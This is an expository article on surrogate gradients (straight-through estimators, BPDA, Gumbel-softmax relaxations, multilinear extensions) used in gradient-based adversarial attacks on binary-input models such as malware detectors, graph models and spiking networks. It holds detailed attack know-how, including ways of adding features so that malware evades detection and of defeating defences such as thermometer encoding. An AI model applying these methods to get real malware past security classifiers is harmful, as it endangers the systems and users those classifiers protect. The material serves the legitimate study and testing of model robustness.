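# Surrogate gradients for binary inputs in gradient-based attacks

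## Why ordinary gradient attacks fail on binary inputs

A surrogate gradient is a substitute derivative that attackers use against machine-learning models containing steps with no useful derivative. The need for one is clearest in models whose input is all bits.

Gradient-based attacks produce adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. For example, changes too faint to notice can make a model label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, and an altered malicious program can get past a detector. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), defines an attack by the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. Gradient attacks normally assume full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights, because the attacker needs the weights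 to compute the derivatives.

### How a gradient attack works

A neural network is a chain of operations. The forward pass runs an input through the chain and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The backward pass goes through the operations in reverse and multiplies their derivatives using the chain rule. The result is the gradient, which gives, for each input coordinate, the rate at which the loss would change if that coordinate increased slightly.

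If a model computes u = 3x and then the loss L = u², the forward pass at x = 0.5 gives u = 1.5 and L = 2.25. The backward pass multiplies the slope of the second step (2u = 3) by the slope of the first (3) to get a gradient of 9, so raising x by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.09. Training uses gradients computed this way to adjust the weights, while an attacker uses them to adjust the input and keeps the weights fixed.

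The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every coordinate once, by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set of inputs by the nearest point inside it. Suppose a grey pixel starts at 0.50, the attacker may change it by at most 0.08, and α is 0.03. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 0.53, then 0.56, then 0.59, and the projection pulls it back to 0.58.

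PGD became the standard attack because it works reliably on ordinary images. Mądry's group restarted it from 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers, which suggested that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. But the pixels in those experiments could take any value in a range. Each PGD step needs a nonzero gradient and coordinates that can move by a small amount, and an attack on binary inputs may lack either one.

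### Inputs made of bits

Every coordinate of a binary input must be 0 or 1. Such inputs are common in malware detection. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) represents a program as a list of bits, each indicating whether a feature is present, such as a call to a particular system function. The attacker may add features but not remove them, because removal could break the malicious program. A program with the bits 100 therefore has four permitted versions (100, 110, 101 and 111), and a program with n absent features has 2^n.

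Graphs are also binary inputs when one bit per pair of nodes records whether an edge connects them. A graph with 1,000 nodes and undirected edges has 499,500 such bits. Scanned text is often binary too, because software that reads bank checks, for example, typically converts the image to black and white before classifying it. Event cameras record changes in brightness rather than brightness itself, and produce a stack of frames in which a 1 marks a pixel that registered a change at that instant. A word of text can be encoded as a "one-hot" block of bits, with one bit for each vocabulary entry and only that word's bit set to 1.

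A valid input is one the real system can receive. All its coordinates must be bits, and it must also satisfy any rules of the domain, such as the add-only rule or the one-hot rule.

For binary inputs, the natural measure of change is the number of bits flipped. The flip budget, k, is the most bits the attacker may flip. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) state the attack on black-and-white images as a search for the bit string that minimizes the model's confidence in the true label while differing from the original in at most k places. With d bits there are at least C(d, k) candidates, the number of ways to choose k positions out of d. For 1,000 bits and 10 flips, that is about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, which would take a computer more than eight million years to test at a billion per second.

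An attacker can flip bits one at a time and keep the flips that help, but this requires running the model once for every bit tried. A gradient attack needs only one forward and one backward pass per round to score every bit, however many bits the input has. For a 1,000-bit input, that means two passes instead of 1,000 runs to score each bit once. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) make this comparison for spiking networks, whose units communicate by all-or-nothing pulses, in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*. The saved computation is the reason to repair gradient attacks for binary inputs when other methods exist.

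Liang's group also divides a gradient attack into three stages (forward pass, backward pass and input update) and identifies a separate difficulty in each of the last two. The gradient can vanish during the backward pass. Even if it doesn't, it can be useless for updating the input, because the gradient is real-valued and the input is binary.

### The zero-gradient failure

Some models take real numbers and convert them to bits internally. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that look up stored bit patterns. These classifiers first convert each measurement with a thermometer code, which writes a 1 for each threshold the measurement reaches and a 0 for each threshold above it. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value 0.7 becomes 1110.

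Suppose an ordinary neural network takes those four bits as input, and the backward pass finds a slope of 2 at the fourth bit, meaning that the loss would rise if the bit went up. The backward pass must then multiply this slope by the derivative of the fourth bit with respect to the measurement. At 0.7 that derivative is 0, because moving the measurement to 0.701 or 0.699 doesn't change the bit, so the product is also 0. The other three bits contribute 0 for the same reason. PGD therefore receives a gradient of 0 and takes a step of size 0, and after a thousand rounds the measurement is still 0.7, even though a move to 0.8 would have switched the fourth bit on.

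A threshold has slope zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope does not exist. Other discrete operations, such as rounding, logic gates, table lookups and choosing one item from a list, cause the same problem. *Off the Rails* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving software, deals with a planner that scores a fixed vocabulary of trajectories and picks the best. It treats that choice as a potential block to gradient attacks and replaces it with a weighted average of all the trajectories, which has a gradient.

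A zero gradient does not show whether an attacker can change the bits. Coutinho and colleagues count the thresholds within the attacker's reach, and if there are none, no permitted change can alter the bits. At 0.7, an attacker limited to changes of 0.05 can reach only the range from 0.65 to 0.75, which contains no threshold, so the input is safe. An attacker allowed changes of 0.15 can reach the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.8 and can produce the codes 1100 or 1111. The gradient at 0.7 is zero in both cases.

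Spiking networks have this problem in every layer, since each unit fires only when its internal voltage crosses a threshold. The methods that train them already replace the missing derivative with one that is non-zero in a window around the threshold. According to Liang and colleagues, the gradient at the input can still be all zeros when too many voltages lie outside that window, and the attack then halts.

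### The rounding failure

A classifier of black-and-white images may be an ordinary neural network with no thresholding step. Although it receives only zeros and ones, its output is also defined for values in between, such as 0.1, so the gradient exists and points in a sensible direction. However, the attacker cannot take a small step in that direction, because each pixel must be either 0 or 1.

Balkanski and colleagues consider workarounds such as letting pixels be grey, running PGD, and rounding the result back to black and white. With a step of 0.1, a black pixel moves from 0 to 0.1 and a white pixel from 1 to 0.9, and rounding returns both to their original values. Repeating the step and the rounding therefore flips none of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit.

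Larger steps can flip too many pixels. With a step of 0.6, a pixel that starts at 0 crosses the midpoint and rounds to 1. PGD moves every pixel by the same amount, so if the gradient pushes half of them towards the opposite colour, 392 pixels flip at once. That is far over a budget of ten, and the digit is probably no longer legible.

PGD usually caps how far any single coordinate may move. Two different bit strings always differ by exactly 1 in some coordinate, so a cap below 1 leaves the original as the only valid input, while a cap of 1 allows every bit string.

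Rounding only at the end helps somewhat, because small steps can then add up, but an attack that succeeds before rounding can fail after it. Suppose ten black pixels each add 1 to the score of a wrong class when they turn white, and the wrong class wins at a score of 2.5. PGD raises all ten pixels equally. At 0.3 each, the score is 3.0 and the relaxed attack succeeds. Rounding then returns all ten pixels and the score to 0, even though turning any three of the pixels fully white would have worked.

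The size of this loss has a known bound. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) concerns attacks whose variables are whole numbers, and it also relaxes them and rounds afterwards. If the attacker is minimising an objective F, has reached the point w, and rounds to ŵ, then

F(ŵ) − F(w) ≤ ∇F(w) · (ŵ − w) + (ξ/2) · ‖ŵ − w‖²

where ξ limits how fast the gradient of F can change. The right-hand side is small when w already lies near whole numbers. In the ten-pixel example F is minus the score, which is linear, so ξ is 0 and the bound gives 10 × 0.3 = 3, exactly what rounding destroyed.

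Ordinary rounding can greatly weaken an attack on real data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tested an attack that makes many small fractional changes against an undefended Android malware detector. The attack succeeded in at most 49.45% of cases with ordinary rounding and in 100% with a more careful rounding rule.

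### Two kinds of surrogate

Both remedies substitute a differentiable function, the surrogate, for the discrete operation. A backward-only surrogate does this only in the backward pass, where it supplies the slope, so the model still computes its output with the true discrete operation. A replacement function does this in both passes, so the surrogate also affects the model's output.

The table follows the value 0.4 through a threshold at 0.5. The surrogate is the simplest one, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has slope 1.

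| | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 0.4 → threshold → 0 → rest of model → loss | loss → rest of model → multiply by 0 → no gradient |
| Backward-only surrogate | 0.4 → threshold → 0 → rest of model → loss | loss → rest of model → multiply by 1 → gradient |
| Replacement function | 0.4 → identity → 0.4 → rest of model → loss | loss → rest of model → multiply by 1 → gradient |

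With a backward-only surrogate, the loss is always that of the original model, and only the direction of the next step is approximate. This kind of substitution broke thermometer encoding, which researchers had proposed as a defence. A replacement function gives an exact gradient, but for a somewhat different model that accepts non-binary inputs such as 0.4.

The table deals with a threshold inside the model. To fix the rounding failure, the attacker also has to treat the rounding as part of the model. The attacker keeps a real number for each bit, called a latent variable, and rounds it to produce the model's input. After one step of 0.1, the latent variable is 0.1 and the model still receives a 0. But the attacker keeps the 0.1, so if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the latent variable reaches 0.6 after six steps and the model receives a 1. A backward-only surrogate carries the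 gradient across the rounding, as it would for any other discrete operation in the model.

*Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2025) attacks event-camera data using one real number for every pixel at every instant. The attack maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, then adds that value to the original bit if the bit is 0 or subtracts it if the bit is 1. A threshold at 0.5 turns the results into the frames that the network receives, and the backward pass treats this threshold as the identity. Every input tested is therefore already binary and needs no rounding at the end.

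Replacement functions suit a different situation, in which the attacker wants to run the model on fractional inputs but the model's output is undefined for them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) give each possible edge flip a value from 0 to 1, treated as the probability of that flip, and cap the sum of these probabilities at the flip budget. Some of the models they attack use a node's number of neighbours to look up a learned set of numbers in a table. The table has entries for two and three neighbours but none for 2.4, which a node can easily have when its edges are probabilities. Supplying a slope in the backward pass would not help, because the forward pass could not finish. Foth and colleagues therefore write a new function that covers the values in between, and require the relaxed model to match the original model's output on every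 graph whose edges are all 0 or 1.

Both remedies differ from a surrogate model, which is a separate network that an attacker trains to imitate the target and then attacks in its place. Coutinho and colleagues use a surrogate model against their memory-based classifiers, which they think cannot be attacked directly with gradients. A surrogate model has to learn the target's behaviour from examples and may learn it badly, whereas a surrogate for a discrete operation replaces one known step and leaves the rest of the target, including its weights, unchanged.

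## Replacing the discrete step only in the backward pass

The straight-through estimator (STE) treats a threshold as the identity function only in the backward pass, so the gradient at each bit passes unchanged to its underlying latent variable.

### The straight-through estimator step by step

An attack on a binary input keeps one latent variable per bit and repeats five steps:

1. Threshold each latent variable to get a bit (1 at 0.5 or above, 0 below).
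2. Run the true model on those bits and compute the loss. If the model is already wrong, stop.
3. Run the backward pass to get the slope of the loss at each bit.
4. Copy each slope, unchanged, to the latent variable behind that bit.
5. Move the latent variables in the direction that raises the loss, keep them between 0 and 1, and go back to step 1.

Suppose a malware detector looks at two binary features, a and b, that the attacker may add to a program. The attacker's loss is L = 3a + 2b − 4ab, which is higher when the program looks more harmless. Either feature helps by itself, but the two together look more suspicious than either alone. The slope of the loss is 3 − 4b with respect to a and 2 − 4a with respect to b. With a step size of 0.1, the attack begins as follows.

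| Round | Latent variables | Bits | Loss | Slopes at those bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 2 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3, −2 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3, −2 |

In round 3 the first latent variable passes 0.5 and its bit flips. The slope at b changes from 2 to −2 because it is now computed for a program that contains a. The second latent variable starts to fall after reaching 0.4, so its bit never flips, and the attack settles on 10, the best of the four possible inputs.

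These are plain gradient steps. PGD keeps only the sign of each slope, so it would raise both latent variables by 0.1 per round until both bits flipped at the same time. At 11 both slopes are negative, so the latent variables drop back to 0.4 and the bits return to 00. The attack then alternates between 00 and 11 and never tries 10. Starting the latent variables at different values, such as 0.1 and 0, makes one bit flip before the other.

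In software the whole method takes one line. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the discrete operation d as

x + sg[ d(x) − x ]

where sg, or "stop-gradient", returns its argument in the forward pass but counts as a constant in the backward pass. For a latent variable of 0.4, the forward pass gives 0.4 + (0 − 0.4) = 0, the correct bit. The backward pass sees x plus a constant, which has slope 1.

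### Hinton's version and Bengio's version

The estimator comes from neural network training. Units that output bits cause the same zero-slope problem as binary inputs, except that training needs gradients for the weights. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted to use such units as switches that could turn off large parts of a network to save computation. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, they compared four ways of getting a gradient through the switches. They named one of them "straight-through" and credited the idea to Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lectures.

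Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, went back to Hinton's lecture and found that its method differs somewhat from the one in the 2013 paper. Hinton's unit outputs 1 with probability σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), the logistic function of its input a, and 0 otherwise. In the backward pass, Hinton said, "we pretend that we've transmitted the real valued probability". The slope is therefore that of the logistic function, σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which is never more than 0.25, whereas the 2013 version uses a slope of 1.

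Later papers have often credited the two versions the wrong way round. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that the name "straight-through" covers both, but reserves it for the probabilistic one. Attack papers mostly use the name for the identity.

Random bits make it possible to work out what the estimator approximates. Bengio and colleagues show that if a unit outputs 1 with probability σ(a), the average loss changes with a at the rate

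σ(a)(1 − σ(a)) · [ L(1) − L(0) ]

where L(1) and L(0) are the losses with the bit on and off. Computing that difference exactly would take an extra run of the model for every bit, which is the expense that gradient attacks avoid. Both straight-through versions use the slope of L at the current bit instead.

Suppose σ(a) is 0.5, L(0) is 2 and L(1) is 3. The true rate is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. If L is linear between 0 and 1, its slope is 1, and Hinton's version gives 0.25. The identity version gives 1, which has the right sign but is four times too large. If L curves between 0 and 1, its slope at either end can differ from L(1) − L(0) and can have the opposite sign. Whether attacks still work despite such errors depends on the surrogate and the loss.

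The 2013 paper also gives an estimator, (h − σ(a)) · L, that is right on average for any loss, where h is the bit the unit drew. In the example it gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 when the bit is 1 and −0.5 × 2 = −1 when the bit is 0. These average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each is far from it. An attacker would have to average over many runs, which is why the biased but steadier straight-through estimator became the usual choice.

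The instruction to treat the threshold as the identity is also ambiguous. An attacker can threshold a latent variable v at 0, or pass v through the logistic function and threshold the result at 0.5, and get the same bits. But at v = 3, the identity rule passes the whole gradient to v in the first design, while in the second the logistic function multiplies it by its slope, about 0.045. Plain gradient steps would then be 22 times smaller. Shekhovtsov and Yanush think this partly explains why researchers have tried so many hand-made slopes and had to tune their scale. The difference disappears under PGD, since multiplying the gradient by 0.045 doesn't change its sign.

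### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned the estimator into a general attack on defended models. They examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients unusable to the attacker. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

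Several of these defences process an image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it as a JPEG or by reducing its number of colour levels. Call the processing g and the classifier f. The processed image looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as that of the identity. At an image x̂ this gives

∇f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker processes the image, computes the gradient of the unprotected classifier at the processed image, and uses that gradient to update the original image. This is the straight-through estimator with a preprocessing step in place of the threshold.

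Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) extends the method to any layer and any surrogate. Let layer i of the network compute fⁱ, with no useful derivative, and let z be the input that reaches it. The attacker finds a differentiable g with g(z) ≈ fⁱ(z), runs the forward pass through fⁱ as usual, and swaps in g for the backward pass only. The chain rule then becomes

gradient ≈ (slope of the layers after i, at fⁱ(z)) × (slope of g, at z) × (slope of the layers before i, at x)

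Only the middle factor is approximate. Because each step is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

BPDA can also replace layers that aren't discrete. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences, rebuilds each image with a generative model before classifying it. This long computation is differentiable in principle, but the gradients vanish and calculating them takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through it and reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% claimed by the defence's designers. BPDA was less effective against Defense-GAN, a similar defence, where it succeeded only 45% of the time.

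### Thermometer encoding

The defence closest to a binary input was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of bits. With l levels, bit k is 1 when the pixel value x is above k/l, so at ten levels a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was designed to break the nearly linear behaviour that some researchers blame for adversarial examples.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced bit k with min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which is x − k/l limited to the range 0 to 1. They state that the encoding is this value rounded down, but that is not true for x = 0.66.

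| Level k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of surrogate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The surrogate is always less than 1, so its floor is 0 for every pixel and every level. Rounding it up gives the encoding, so the printed "floor" is presumably a mistake for "ceiling". This doesn't affect the attack, because BPDA uses only the slope of the surrogate and gets the bits from the real encoder.

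The surrogate is also a poor approximation under BPDA's condition that g(z) ≈ fⁱ(z). At level 6, its value is 0.06, but the true bit is 1.

Its slopes are also crude, because a pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's slopes at only the levels that are already on. If a pixel is at 0.69 and the attacker may change it by 0.031, it can reach any value from 0.659 to 0.721. The only level that can change is level 7, which switches on above 0.7. Level 7 is off, so the gradient omits it and sums the slopes at six levels that cannot change. Only if that sum happens to push the pixel past 0.7 does level 7 enter the gradient, and only then can the attacker tell whether the move helped.

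Even so, the slopes were good enough. One likely reason is that neighbouring bits of a thermometer code nearly always agree, so a trained network probably responds to them in similar ways, and the slopes at lower levels give some indication of the effect of the next level. An attack can also change many pixels and doesn't need the right direction for all of them.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The defence's designers had tested it with their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent, which works directly on the encoded bits. The table gives the share of images the model still classified correctly under each attack. A change of 0.031 is 8 of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

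| Model | Largest change per pixel | Designers' own attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0.015 | not reported | 1% |
| Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |

The encoding alone therefore gave no measurable protection. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples produced during training, did give some. But Mądry's group had used the same training without the encoding, and their model kept 47% accuracy at the same distortion, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack the designers used in training, which meant the model had not adapted to a stronger one.

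The designers' own results had already shown a sign of gradient masking. Adversarial images made for a different model cut the accuracy of the 80% model to 67%, which was a larger drop than an attacker with full access to the model had achieved, even though full access should make an attack more effective.

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, reached a similar conclusion by attacking a surrogate model. They added random noise of different strengths to the test images, recorded the scores that the defended model gave each class, and trained the surrogate on those scores. Attacking the surrogate produced slightly changed images that also fooled the thermometer-encoded model. Since this method never needed a derivative of the encoding, the result is evidence that the model itself was weak, and that evidence doesn't depend on BPDA's substitute derivative.

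### Why the forward pass must stay discrete here

Using the surrogate in both passes means attacking a smooth version of the model. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against thermometer encoding than using the surrogate only in the backward pass, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

With thermometer encoding, using the surrogate in the forward pass gives the network inputs of a kind it was not trained on. A pixel of 0.66 should be encoded as six ones and four zeros, but the surrogate encodes it as 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. These values sum to 1.86 instead of 6.

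The slopes are then wrong too. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds up the ten bits, subtracts 4, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On the true bits it outputs 2 and has a slope of 1 at each bit, so BPDA gets a pixel gradient of 6 from this unit, 1 for each level that is on. With the surrogate in both passes, the unit's inputs add up to only 1.86, so it outputs 0, has a slope of 0, and gives the pixel no gradient.

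This surrogate also differs from the true encoding for every pixel above 0.1, although a replacement function must match the encoding on valid inputs.

### Later uses of BPDA

BPDA soon became a standard tool. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), a software library for adversarial attacks, includes it as a wrapper for any preprocessing step. The user supplies either a function g or its derivative, and the library uses the true step in the forward pass and the substitute in the backward pass. If g is the identity, this is the straight-through estimator. The attacker must still choose g, and no wrapper can check whether it is good enough.

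Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a colour printer followed by a phone camera, a discrete operation that no one could write as a formula. They printed each altered image, photographed it, cropped the photograph and ran the classifier on the result. In the backward pass, they treated the printer and camera as the identity function.

The experiment used six photographs, five of which the classifier got right before any attack. Ordinary PGD, with changes of at most 4/255, fooled the classifier on all six digital files, but the classifier got three of them right after they were printed and photographed. When the attack used the straight-through estimator, the classifier got none of the printed images right. It got three of the same six right as digital files, because the attack had optimised the loss on photographs of the prints. Six images are too few for a reliable success rate,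 though the pattern was the same for PGD at 8/255 and 16/255.

Xu and colleagues argue that the identity is the best possible surrogate here. Brightening a pixel in the file brightens it in the photograph, so the approximate gradient always has the correct sign, which is all PGD uses. This holds if each pixel in the photograph depends only on the matching pixel in the file. If the printer blurs neighbouring pixels together, or the crop is off by a pixel, part of the gradient assigned to one pixel belongs to another. The team found some imperfect crops and cites misalignment as one reason its attack raised the loss less than a purely digital one.

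In a simple binary input, each latent variable controls one bit, so any positive surrogate slope gives PGD the same sign and therefore the same step. In a thermometer code where one pixel controls ten bits, the sign depends on how the surrogate weights those bits.

In a second experiment, Xu's group attacked an object detector in a driving simulator by altering a patch on an object in a 3D scene. They could not use the identity as the surrogate gradient because the patch appears in the camera image at a different size, position and angle. They kept the simulator's true renderer in the forward pass and used a separate, differentiable renderer in the backward pass. With changes of at most 8/255 to the patch, a standard object-detection score fell from 43.29% to 4.22%.

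### Sampling the bits

A fixed threshold gives the same bit for a latent variable of 0.51 as for one of 0.99. If the attacker instead draws each bit at random, as Hinton's unit does, bits whose latent variables are near 0.5 vary from round to round, and the attack tries combinations that a fixed threshold would miss. But a random draw has no derivative. The usual remedy, published in 2017 by Jang and colleagues and by Maddison and colleagues, is to add random noise first and make the rest of the calculation differentiable.

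For a single bit the method is called binary Concrete. Let v be the latent variable and u a random number between 0 and 1. The relaxed bit is

s = σ( (v + n) / τ ), with n = ln u − ln(1 − u)

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. Rounding s gives 1 whenever v + n is positive, which happens with probability σ(v). If v is 1, that is 73% of the time. A draw of u = 0.3 gives n = −0.85 and a bit of 1, while u = 0.2 gives n = −1.39 and a bit of 0.

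Gumbel-softmax does the same for a choice among several options, such as the words in a one-hot block. *Differentiable DAG Sampling* (2022), which applies it to learning the structure of graphs, gives the formula

Uᵢ = exp( (ln φᵢ + Gᵢ) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( (ln φⱼ + Gⱼ) / τ )

where φᵢ is the probability of option i and each Gᵢ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which one can compute as −ln(−ln u). With two options the formula reduces to binary Concrete.

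Suppose three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. The noisy scores are then −0.59, 0.00 and −1.91, so this draw selects the second word. At a temperature of 1, the relaxed values are 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09. At 0.1, they are 0.003, 0.997 and almost 0, which is close to a one-hot block.

An attacker who sends these fractions to the model is using a surrogate in both passes. The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax sends the one-hot block 010 and uses the fractions only for the gradient. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) writes it as

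gradient = ∂f(D)/∂D · d softmax_τ(θ + G)/dθ

where D is the one-hot block, f is the loss, θ holds the latent variables and softmax_τ is the formula above, with θ in place of ln φ. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), on software agents that learn to send each other messages, uses this version so that the agents exchange real symbols during training as well as afterwards. In an attack, the benefit is that every input tested already satisfies the one-hot rule.

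### What temperature does

In the straight-through version, temperature affects only the slope. It doesn't change the forward pass, because dividing all the noisy scores by the same number doesn't change which one is largest. For a single bit, the slope depends on how close v + n is to zero, where the bit would flip.

| v + n | Slope at τ = 1 | Slope at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.35 |
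| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00000002 |

At a temperature of 1, the slope varies little between draws. At 0.1, it is large when the draw is nearly a tie and negligible otherwise. With v at 0, only about one draw in twenty is within 0.1 of a tie.

This explains two warnings in the literature that sound different. *Beyond ReinMax* says low temperatures give low bias but high variance, meaning that the gradient is closer to correct on average but individual estimates scatter widely. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* warns that a very low temperature makes gradients vanish. Most draws give a vanishing gradient, and a few large gradients keep the average up. An attack that runs for only a few dozen rounds may never get a large gradient for a particular bit.

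Shekhovtsov and Yanush measured how closely such estimators match the direction of the true gradient. They trained a network that compresses documents into 8, 64 or 256 random bits, and compared each estimate with a nearly exact gradient averaged over 1,000 samples. With few bits, the straight-through and Gumbel-softmax estimators repeatedly pointed the wrong way, but all of them improved as the number of bits grew. Using the identity slope or replacing the random draw with a fixed threshold added error to Hinton's version. The improvement with more bits is encouraging for attackers because most binary inputs have hundreds of bits or more, but these measurements concern units inside a network during training.

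### Separate temperatures for the two passes

The random draw and the slope serve different purposes, so an attacker may want to adjust the amount of randomness and the slope separately. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax only partly allows this, because the amount of randomness in its forward pass is fixed. An older variant, softmax STE, draws from softmax(θ/τ) and takes the slope from the same formula, so a single temperature sets both.

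Shah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, use two temperatures. The forward pass draws from softmax(θ/τ_f) and the backward pass takes its slope from softmax(θ/τ_b). For one bit with latent variable v, the probability of a 1 is σ(v/τ_f), and the slope is

(1/τ_b) · σ(v/τ_b) · (1 − σ(v/τ_b))

Suppose v is 1. With a single temperature of 0.1, the bit is 1 in more than 99.99% of draws, but the slope is only 0.0005. With a single temperature of 0.7, the slope rises to 0.22, but the bit is 0 in about one draw in five. Setting τ_f to 0.1 and τ_b to 0.7 keeps the bit at 1 in nearly every draw and gives a slope of 0.22, almost 500 times the slope at a single temperature of 0.1. Setting τ_f to 0 removes the randomness, so the forward pass uses an ordinary threshold while the backward pass still uses a smooth slope.

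Shah and colleagues describe the size of the gradient as inversely proportional to the temperature τ_b. This is true when τ_b is high compared with the latent variable, or when the bit is close to a tie. Further from a tie, lowering τ_b shrinks the gradient, as in the example.

The team trained a network with two layers of 200 binary units to recognise pictures of clothing, and searched a grid of forward and backward temperatures, averaging the results over five runs. The best values were 0.1 and 0.7. The grid includes every setting where the two temperatures are equal, which is softmax STE, so the decoupled method's best result was almost bound to be at least as good as that of softmax STE. It is more informative that the best two temperatures were so far apart, and that they also differed in two other kinds of network. All three experiments trained networks, where a unit that stops receiving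 gradients stops learning. A latent variable in an attack can get stuck in the same way if its slope shrinks to almost nothing, which leaves its bit fixed. A higher backward temperature would restore that slope without making the tested inputs more random.

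## Replacement functions and the condition that they agree on valid inputs

A replacement function also runs in the forward pass, so its values matter as much as its slopes. Logic gates, which combine bits into new bits, are the simplest discrete operations to replace.

### Logic gates as arithmetic

NOT flips a bit, so its formula is 1 − x. AND outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 when at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 when exactly one is. The table gives a formula for each and its value on the four possible pairs of bits.

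| Gate | Formula | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | xy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | x + y − xy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | x + y − 2xy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row matches the gate's truth table, and the formulas also have slopes. The slope of the XOR formula with respect to x is 1 − 2y, which is 1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1. These signs are correct because switching x on turns XOR on when y is 0 and off when y is 1.

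Attacks use XOR to apply flips. If a is the original bit and b is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, the new bit is a XOR b. Foth and colleagues alter each edge of a graph with the formula a + (1 − 2a)b, which expands to a + b − 2ab. If an edge is present (a = 1) and its flip probability b is 0.3, the new value is 0.7, the probability that the edge survives.

An attacker can replace a large circuit gate by gate, and the result will be correct on bits, but it may not be what the attacker wants at values between 0 and 1. For example, the circuit "x AND NOT x" always outputs 0, but its formula is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 0.5. This happens because the AND formula treats its two inputs as unrelated, although both come from the same bit. The attacker can fix this by multiplying out the formula and replacing every x² with x, which changes nothing on bits because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Then x − x² becomes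 x − x, which is 0 everywhere.

The same thing happens if XOR is built from the other gates, as "(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)". The gate formulas give (x + y − xy)(1 − xy), which is 0.5625 at (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying out and replacing x² with x and y² with y gives x + y − 2xy, which is 0.5 at the same point.

### The multilinear extension

A polynomial with no squares or higher powers is linear in each variable separately: with the other variables fixed, its graph against the remaining one is a straight line. For any function f of n bits, exactly one such polynomial matches f on all 2^n bit strings. This is the multilinear extension of f:

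F(x) = Σ_b f(b) · Π_i pᵢ(b), where pᵢ(b) = xᵢ if bᵢ = 1, and 1 − xᵢ if bᵢ = 0

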